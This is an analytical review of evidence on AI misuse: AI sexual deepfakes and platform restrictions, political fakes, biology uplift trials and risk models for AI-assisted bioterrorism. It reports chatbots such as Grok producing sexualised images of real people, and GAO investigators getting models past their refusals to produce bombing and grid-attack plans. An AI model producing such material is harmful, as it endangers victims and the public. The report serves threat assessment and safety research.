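Both records show that a lack of reported cases can mean little when nobody was in a position to report them. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that a group is using AI. If outsiders would notice such use 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 9%. If they would notice it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. (This assumes no false alarms.) For a Nigerian camp in 2024, the chance of outsiders noticing was surely closer to 10%.

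A lack of reported AI use can mean that nobody is using it, that people are using it undetected, or that they will use it later. Each explanation requires different evidence.

| Meaning of the silence | Possible example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| No use | Al-Shabaab's propaganda, which worked well without AI | Interviews with former members; tests of whether AI helps with the task |
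| Unseen use | Boko Haram, 2023 to 2025 | Interviews; seized devices; AI companies' records |
| Delayed use | The network attacks of autumn 2026 | Counts of all attacks over time; tests of when cheap models become good enough |

No single body holds all of this evidence. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the security expert Rebecca Hersman notes that AI companies see suspicious users, intelligence agencies hold secret reports, and researchers like Juelich gather information in interviews. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this evidence. They could at least tell whether a refused user gave up or moved to another company, provided that company also participated.

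Delay is the hardest possibility for forecasters to deal with, because a record of little misuse looks the same a month before a rise as it does when no rise is coming. Broekaert and Clarke describe terrorists' adoption of technology as clumsy experiments, then gradual refinement, then a sharp rise in effective use, and finally a contest with the authorities. Boko Haram's work on drones roughly followed the first three stages. An analyst who averaged cyberattacks over the two years to August 2026 would have had a precise figure that was badly wrong by October. Asking what the attackers were waiting for, and regularly testing whether it had arrived, would have been more useful.

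Network attacks are a poor guide to how fast terrorism might change. A cybercriminal can try a new tool on a thousand targets in a week and lose nothing when it fails, whereas a bomb-maker who trusts a bad answer may die. CSIS's argument for caution therefore applies fully to the bomb-maker but hardly at all to the cybercriminal. Trials of biological weapons are slower still, so a long period without attacks would be normal even if AI were steadily making them easier.

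## AI-made sexual images and political fakes before and after new restrictions

People who want a fake nude of a classmate often ask for it on an open forum, whereas a commander who asks a chatbot about a captured rifle leaves no public trace. Sexual fakes of real people are also common enough to count weekly, so researchers should be able to detect a fall after a new restriction. In 2025 and 2026, a popular image tool got new limits, payment companies pressured a site that shares image models, the best-known site for sexual fakes closed, and the United States made publishing such fakes a federal crime.

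| Change | What researchers counted | Result | How long it lasted | Where activity went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok limits image editing on X, January 2026 | Share of its images showing people in little clothing | Fell from 53% to under 10% | Measured only to mid-January, probably longer | Grok's own website and app |
| Civitai tightens its content rules, April 2025 | New rule-breaking models each month | 451 before, 446 after | No real fall | Copies on an archive site |
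| Civitai bans models of real people, May 2025 | Copies on another site | Size of any fall unknown | Unknown | Over 5,000 models reappeared on Hugging Face |
| MrDeepfakes closes, a week after the House passes the Take It Down Act, spring 2025 | Weekly posts on three other forums | Rose on all three | At least to September 2025 | Perhaps those forums |
| The Act's duties for platforms begin, May 2026 | Nothing yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

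### Limits on Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photo by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Demand rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women.

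On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The best before-and-after figures come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. If the total number of images had stayed the same, there would have been at least 81% fewer such pictures. Conger and colleagues report that the total also fell significantly.

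Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because a craze that starts with a celebrity's joke tends to fade. The second sample also predates or coincides with X's announcement of its block, so it can't separate the block's effect from the paywall's. But the block had some direct effect. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterward ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

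The longest study of what remained after the restrictions is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). They sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it made an image. In 3% of these, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of someone who appeared to be real, and Grok complied. The rate varied from day to day but did not fade over the period. Many users got these images by asking for small changes to clothing or pose, which a nudity filter could easily miss.

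The 53%, 10% and 3% figures can't be read as one continuous decline, because AI Forensics counted anybody in little clothing, whatever the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower category. Fontana and colleagues also had no sample from before the limits and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Other evidence that the fall lasted is second-hand. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation in which researchers said they had seen fewer such images on X since January. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, which suggests the filters were having some effect. However, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not demonstrated that its safeguards worked.

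Casual searching is a poor way to judge how common these images are. NCOSE (2026), an American campaign group against sexual exploitation, cites an NBC News investigation that found "dozens" of such images and videos on X in a month that spring. Fontana and colleagues' sample contained about 1,500 cases from little more than five weeks, and it covered only part of what Grok produced.

The January limits did not cover Grok's own website and app. On 19 January AI Forensics looked at 2,000 conversations there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was much more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes later tests by nine reporters, who found that Grok would still sexualise photos of people even after the reporters said those people had not consented. According to the security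 company Malwarebytes, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

None of this shows how many people moved from X to the website, which had offered an adult mode since August 2025. Even if many did, the harm per image may have fallen. On X, the picture appeared under the woman's own post, where her friends and employer could see it. A picture made in private can still do great damage, but only if its maker shares it, and some makers won't.

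### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share image models, including small add-on files that teach an image generator to copy a particular face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (15%) imitated real people.

Civitai's earlier rules on this had little effect. In August 2024 it banned requests for real people on its marketplace, where users paid each other to make models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that such requests continued. It identified 323 between October 2023 and January 2025, 289 of them for images of women. Most were not openly sexual, but a model made to reproduce an actress's face could later be used to make sexual images of her.

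In May 2025 Civitai banned AI models of real people site-wide. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors as well as new laws. It lost its card processor that month anyway, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Tensor.Art, an obvious alternative for Civitai's users, soon restricted pornography and celebrity models, also because of pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes. Because a few payment companies serve most commercial sites, they can also put pressure on the sites users move to.

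404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a large general site for AI models. If the earlier count of 33,804 is about right, roughly 15% of the banned models were public again. Others remain on the computers of people who had already downloaded them. To build a threat model, we need to know whether the ban led people to make fewer sexual fakes, but nobody has measured this.

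Civitai made an earlier rule change on 23 April 2025. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, identified 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the main hosting sites forbid or restrict. The number of new such models on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. Almost four-fifths of those added to CivArchive, an archive site, in April arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai's rules changed.

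Wang and colleagues call this a migration, which seems too strong. Only 12% of the models they found on CivArchive had disappeared from their original site, so most of the copies were apparently backups. The monthly count would also miss any models that Civitai had deleted, because it comes from models the researchers could still find by searching. Only 935 of the models, or 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person. The rest were mostly general pornography or copies of cartoon characters. We can therefore learn little from these figures about the people Civitai's later ban was meant to protect.

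### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes how many of the forum's members moved there. At its peak in 2023, the site hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. It shut down on 5 May 2025, after a company it relied on withdrew service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had promised to sign.

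Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other forums. For each forum, they built a weighted mix of ordinary pornography sections whose combined past activity closely matched that of the deepfake section. They used this mix to predict how the deepfake section would have grown without the two events, then compared that prediction with its actual growth through the end of September.

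Activity rose above the prediction on all three sites. One forum gained an average of 737 posts a week, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, gained about 3,300. The third site gained about 100 posts a week in its section for AI-made images, but its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no clear change. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and judged that 86% were requests for sexual fakes, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

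Users leaving MrDeepfakes probably explain only a little of this. The site had accumulated about 49,000 posts in some seven years, an average of well under 200 a week. The first forum alone gained several times that many per week, and its rise had begun in March, before either event. More likely, AI tools were improving and more people were trying them. If so, ordinary pornography was a poor guide to how quickly the fakes would have grown without the two events, and the conclusion that those events caused an increase is too strong. The study is much better evidence that they produced no visible collapse on these forums. It can't show whether the total across all sites rose or fell, because nobody measured what vanished with MrDeepfakes.

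### The Take It Down Act

The Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them on request. Only the same study of three forums has measured the effect of the criminal provision, and it cannot separate that effect from the effect of MrDeepfakes closing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that any of the forums was taking material down. Posters carried on, which is unsurprising because deterrence depends so much on the likelihood of getting caught.

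There is no before-and-after measurement for the platform duties, but Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that provides a good baseline. Researchers posted intimate AI-made images on X and reported them. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported as copyright breaches. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the law has changed how X responds, but not whether people make fewer fakes. Faster removal should still reduce the harm each fake does.

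### What restrained political fakes in 2024

There is no comparable weekly count of political fakes, so the best evidence on what restrains them is still 55 interviews by Daepp and colleagues. They held these in Taiwan around the January 2024 vote and in India that June, mostly just after the results. The interviews pointed more to fear of the law, reputation and sceptical audiences than to poor tools.

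These fears changed what people made as well as how much they made. Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether they flattered or attacked the politician. Indian influencers and consultants tended to make obvious, flattering ones, since a cartoonish video praising their own candidate was unlikely to bring a lawsuit or a scandal. One technology reporter told the researchers that deepfakes had ended up being used for voter outreach and jokes. People had moved from a harmful use to a fairly harmless one, a kind of displacement that studies of burglary rarely have reason to look for.

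In Taiwan the team interviewed only people who track and fight propaganda, so the first-hand accounts of restraint come from India. The most important gap in the evidence concerns people who had secretly made vicious fakes. They would have been among the least likely to agree to an interview with researchers from Microsoft. The anonymous and foreign operators whom interviewees described were little affected by these restraints and valued AI mainly for efficiency. It helped them with languages and let them reword one message many times so that it seemed to come from many different people.

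### The American midterms of 2026

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI on a large scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports one count of spending for the November midterms, which was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026).

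The advertisements do not by themselves show that the norm Daepp and colleagues described had collapsed, because they ranged from AI pictures used in place of stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. An unlabelled AI sunrise behind a smiling candidate misleads nobody about anything important. It is not misuse in the sense of a deliberate attempt to cause harm, and there was never a norm against it. The fabricated monologue differs because it puts words in a real person's mouth, though how much it deceives depends on whether viewers can tell it is fake.

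Neither the spending total nor the 70% figure distinguishes between these cases. Showing that a norm had weakened would require counting hidden attacks on opponents the same way in 2024 and 2026. The 3,000-fold rise doesn't show this, because it starts from only about $60,000. Most of the growth was probably ordinary production work moving to a cheaper tool.

The rise casts some doubt on the view that technical limits mattered little, because AI video became far better and cheaper in those two years as its use in campaigns grew enormously. But both parties could buy the same tools, and Republican groups placed nine-tenths of the advertisements, so the tools alone can't explain the imbalance. A few big spenders may account for it, or Republican consultants may have expected less criticism from their own voters for using AI.

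American political advertisements generally name their sponsor, so these groups could be identified. That restrained them only if voters, donors or courts were likely to punish them, and that likelihood can change quickly. The first campaign to invent a speech for its opponent makes the national news, but the fiftieth may not. A car immobilizer works just as well after thieves have stolen the car next door, whereas a norm weakens each time somebody breaks it without being punished. An analyst who relies on reputation as an inhibiting condition should therefore check whether it still holds after every conspicuous violation.

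### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Foreign governments have even less to fear from another country's voters. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

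The parts of the campaign that reached people relied on the credibility of others. The research centre employed local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and the articles appeared in outlets that readers may already have trusted. The comments had no trusted source behind them, and although the text was easy to produce, it did not find an audience. The difficulty of reaching people was therefore an inhibiting condition for the comments, and an editor phoning a new contributor might have been one for the articles. Neither condition depends on knowing who is behind the campaign.

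OpenAI can describe only what its own users did, and it had a reason to publicise the accounts it caught. An official denial shows that officials noticed a claim, but not that the public believed it.

### Which restraints depend on being identifiable

The norm against sexual fakes is strong. In surveys cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, people in several countries overwhelmingly condemn making and sharing them, though some are more lenient about looking at them. The forums still grew, because disapproval has no consequences for anonymous posters.

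Being identifiable to a company is not enough to deter misuse either. After 8 January, the people making images through Grok's public account were paying subscribers, so X presumably had their billing details, and their requests were public. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 accounts still obtained sexual fakes. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, about 34 each, which suggests that nobody stepped in early. Indian fact-checkers had the impression that a one-dollar charge discouraged voice cloning because it tied users to an account. The Grok figures suggest that being tied to an account does little to discourage misuse once users learn that nobody acts on it.

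Law and reputation therefore deter misuse only when someone can connect the act to a person, someone is willing to act on it, and the person responsible has something to lose. Where any of these is missing, an analyst should not lower the estimated attempt rate on account of either. A block built into an image tool works without these conditions, and affects a stranger abroad as much as a neighbour. Payment companies can apply pressure without knowing the user's name, but only to a company that depends on card payments. Civitai, which had investors and three million registered users to keep, gave way. This pressure doesn't work on an archive run by volunteers or a model on somebody's own computer, because there are no payments to cut off.

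Many of the people posting on 4chan may be easier to deter than they seem. They are anonymous on the forum, but someone who asks for a fake of a colleague or classmate could lose a job, a school place or a marriage if the police or the victim finds out. Tracing even a modest share of them could deter the others. By contrast, naming a Russian operator does him little harm, and his employer may even approve.

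## Controlled tests of what AI help adds and what safeguards stop

When X restricted Grok, the craze for bikini pictures may already have been fading, so counting pictures could not isolate the effect of the restriction. An uplift trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning access to the AI. Everyone attempts the same task, some with a chatbot and the internet and the rest with the internet alone, and the difference in success between the two groups is the uplift. The term *uplift* is slightly loaded because it implies that AI improves results, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

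A trial also shows how many people fail even with AI, which matters just as much for a threat model. If 5% of participants succeed with the internet and 10% succeed with AI, the uplift is twofold, but 90% of those with AI still fail. They may be clumsy or impatient, or believe a wrong answer. These are all inhibiting conditions, and the failure rate measures their combined strength.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

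*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups got safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they involved no dangerous virus.

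The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anything from under 2% to about 17%.

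The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it does not show that the AI made no difference.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, although excluding people who dropped out can unbalance the groups. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps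 tracked. An analysis designed after the main results were in combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These findings agree with one another, but they aren't independent because they all come from the same 153 people.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They were too optimistic about novices even without AI, much as the former weapons scientists were when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first asked them how hard it would be to make an anthrax weapon.

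### Unskilled hands or bad advice

She attributes such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. The trial only partly supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any chatbot, which fits the idea that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. But growing cells was supposed to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials.

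Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent bad advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The models' bad advice was therefore part of what held the novices back in 2025, and a new release can quickly remove that kind of barrier.

AI of the same generation helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices could have gotten more out of them. According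 to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), two earlier exercises, by OpenAI and RAND, had found no significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack.

The gap between the computer and laboratory results probably arose because the internet group had enough time over eight weeks to find much of what it needed, while the AI group lost some of its advantage to wrong answers. A real attacker in no hurry might gain equally little from a mid-2025 model. Poor laboratory skills alone would not explain the gap. If AI raised the chance of finding the right information from 20% to 80%, and one person in ten had the skill to use it, success would still rise fourfold, from 2% to 8%.

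### From the trial to an attacker

The trial differs from a real attempt in ways that push the estimate in both directions.

| Feature of the trial | Compared with a real attacker, participants' chances were probably |
|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory, with materials supplied | Too high |
| Separate tasks, some of them simplified | Too high |
| Hourly pay and nothing to hide | Too high |
| Safety filters switched off | Too high for users of filtered models |
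| Only eight weeks | Too low |
| No help from other people | Too low |
| Models from mid-2025 | Too low |

Nobody knows the combined effect of these problems. The most serious is the age of the models, which are now well over a year old. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalls that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher would like to see such a trial about every six months, and thinks skilled organisers are harder to find than money. Even then, most trials may be inconclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot, predicts that most such studies will be too small for real statistical power and recommends weighing the numbers together with observations of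 how people worked.

A newer trial, reported in November in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), provides much weaker evidence. Twenty people wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, ten using Reflection's new model Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3, but no one did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense. It was designed to test whether releasing Beam would make matters worse than they already were, and 20 people, with one extreme result among them, are too few to answer even that question. The company has begun work on laboratory trials.

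### What gets past the safeguards

Other testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that two of the four produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid, each in under 12 hours. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. None of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

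The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, and the investigators got round them with well-known techniques. This is strong evidence that a persistent person could do the same. It doesn't give a success rate, because the investigators tried only one scenario on each platform. Federal investigators are also unusual users, because their job was to continue after a refusal and they didn't have to worry about the police when an account was suspended.

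Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, launched a benchmark in July that measures how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In the pilot, which Adam Hadley describes in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, his team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user gave. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but far fewer about planning and avoiding detection.

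These averages don't reflect what any real user would face. Twenty-three of the 27 models were open-weight, and two of those had their safety training deliberately removed and answered 89% and 100% of requests. Most people use a handful of hosted chatbots, some of which did much better, while a determined attacker would look for the most compliant model that was capable enough. An investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate also found wide differences among popular chatbots. Eight of ten gave usable help to simulated teenagers planning violence, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

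### How long people keep trying

Hadley calls his figures lower bounds because the testers asked each question once and never tried again after a refusal. That is right for someone who keeps asking. For someone who gives up at the first refusal, one question is the whole test. The difference can be written as

$$P = \frac{1-r}{1-r(1-g)}$$

where *r* is the chance that the model refuses any one attempt, *g* is the chance that the user gives up after a refusal, and *P* is the chance that the user eventually gets an answer. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds. In practice users may learn to ask better, or the company may close their accounts.

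| Chance of giving up after each refusal (*g*) | Gets an answer if the model refuses 80% | Gets an answer if the model refuses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 10% | 71% | 53% |
| Never gives up | 100% | 100% |

Better refusals halve the success rate of people who give up easily but reduce it much less for persistent people. Benchmarks measure *r*, but an analyst also needs *g* to work out how much misuse a safeguard prevents. Testers can't supply *g* because they don't want the answer for themselves.

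Evidence on *g* from real users is patchy. Boko Haram's trained members got around refusals, and a few accounts on X each got dozens of sexual deepfakes from Grok, so some users are very persistent. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, but it would not include anyone who dropped the idea after a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, though they were answering test questions and had no harmful purpose to hide or reconsider.

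### What testers don't have to fear

Trials give participants a motive to do the task. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. A trial that pays people to persist cannot test Amodei's suggestion that disturbed loners may lack patience, or show whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back. The United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in biology and biomedicine, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and hardly any of them carry out attacks.

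Whether people trust the AI also matters. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. A wrong answer wasted an afternoon for these novices, but someone working with explosives might lose a hand, and may reasonably hesitate to follow instructions he can't check.

The trial also recorded every conversation, but this didn't worry participants because their work was legal. A would-be attacker who believes that the company reads suspicious requests may never ask, or may ask so vaguely that the answer is useless. Even with a good plan, he still has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and avoid making neighbours curious. The laboratory took care of all this for the trial's participants. Forecasters seem to give these later barriers considerable weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's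 *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### An experiment on giving up

AI companies could measure *g* without giving anyone a dangerous answer. Whenever the model refused a request for help with fraud, for example, the company would randomly give the user one of three responses: a plain refusal, a refusal with a warning that staff may review the conversation, or a refusal with a one-day suspension. It would then count how many people in each group tried again within a month. If 30% tried again after a plain refusal and 25% after a warning, the company would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large service could probably find that many quickly.

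Permanent bans are harder to assign at random, because it would be wrong for a company to leave a dangerous account open for an experiment. But if the company bans accounts above some risk score, it can compare users just above that score with users just below it, who should be similar. It would have to recognise banned users who returned under another name, perhaps by their payment cards or devices. Counting banned accounts is not enough, because the count doesn't measure what the people behind them did next.

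A warning could look more effective than it is if users keep trying undetected. Some may reword their requests well enough to get past the filter, so reviewers would need to read a random sample of later conversations without knowing who had been warned. Others will switch to a rival company's model, which several companies could partly detect by running the experiment together, or to an open model, which they could not detect. Many of the people a filter stops are also innocent. A nursing student who rephrases a question about overdoses after a mistaken refusal would count as a repeat offender unless somebody checked.

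The experiment would also miss anyone who never asks because they expect to be caught. To estimate how many people this deters, companies could announce their monitoring in some countries before others and compare the number of harmful requests, much as researchers compared Britain with its neighbours when police advertised against booters. Fraud and sexual deepfakes involve enough offenders for either design to work. Mass killing involves far too few, so an analyst would have to start from the estimate for fraudsters and guess how much more persistent would-be mass killers are.

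## Risk models and developers' safety frameworks

A few analysts have already estimated how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Righetti (2025) did so for a deliberate epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He wrote the study, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, to work out what companies' test results imply about real danger.

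### A lone attacker in six numbers

Righetti multiplies six numbers, four of which differ between groups of people. The table shows his estimates before AI and, where they change, in a scenario with more capable AI.

| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Other science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
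| Would also manage the steps outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The scenario begins when AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it must enable ten more science graduates in every hundred to complete the laboratory work within three months. It must also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. (The 2025 laboratory trial found no sign of such a rise, though it could not quite rule one out.)

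Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% before AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% after (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume no added safeguards.

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the study defines it as the share who succeed. Only the second definition fits his results. Multiplying the numbers above gives 0.16% before AI and 1.1% after, whereas treating the third row as the share who fail would give 2.7% after. His text also mentions 50% for novices at one point, which would give 2%.

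### How many would try

Righetti defines an attempt as at least a month's work towards using a virus as a weapon. Nobody has a record of how often people do this, so he looked for comparisons. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He judged from this and a second list of cases that science graduates might have tried to start an epidemic about twice in 30 years, or 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Comparisons with plots against American presidents, and with how often people act violently on extreme beliefs, gave higher and lower figures. Some of the experts he surveyed gave rates thousands of times higher, which he thought unreasonable and mostly set aside.

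Righetti says his figure for biologists could be ten times too high or too low. Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight public cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

AI companies could improve on this, since they see some attempts that never become public. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", though such work is not necessarily an attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents some of the cases of abuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to judge how far AI increased each attacker's speed, scale and depth. A selection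 of cases can't provide a rate, which would require a company to publish how many users it investigated and how many seemed to mean harm.

Righetti gives trained biologists ten times the attempt rate of other graduates, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Amodei assumes nearly the opposite, that people with such skills usually have too much to lose to try. This assumption greatly affects how much of the risk comes from AI. If biologists were no more likely to try than other graduates, the risk before AI would be 0.05% a year, and AI would raise it 17-fold, to 0.9%. The final risk would be slightly lower than in Righetti's version, but nearly all of it would come from AI.

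In the AI scenario, Righetti also doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists, reasoning that more people will try something once they think it might work. Without that doubling, the risk would reach 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

### How long they would last, and what would stop them

Righetti quantifies Amodei's suggestion that would-be attackers lack patience. He estimates that of those who spend one month on a plot, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He based this on past terrorist plots and a survey, then checked it against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Gym membership is a poor proxy for terrorist plotting, but all the comparisons show a steep early drop.

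In the survey, about 85% of the predicted laboratory successes by science graduates came from the few who would work for at least six months. AI that helps only these people can't raise the total very much. To raise it substantially, AI would have to help people who give up after three to six months succeed before they quit, so a trial should measure how quickly novices succeed as well as how many do.

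The step outside the laboratory includes getting materials, setting up a workplace, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti again had only rough comparisons for the chance of success. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Four difficult tasks with a 30% failure rate each would give a 24% chance of success. The highest rate came from famous heists, of which 18 of 23 succeeded. He then allowed for the likelihood that anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would be unusually capable.

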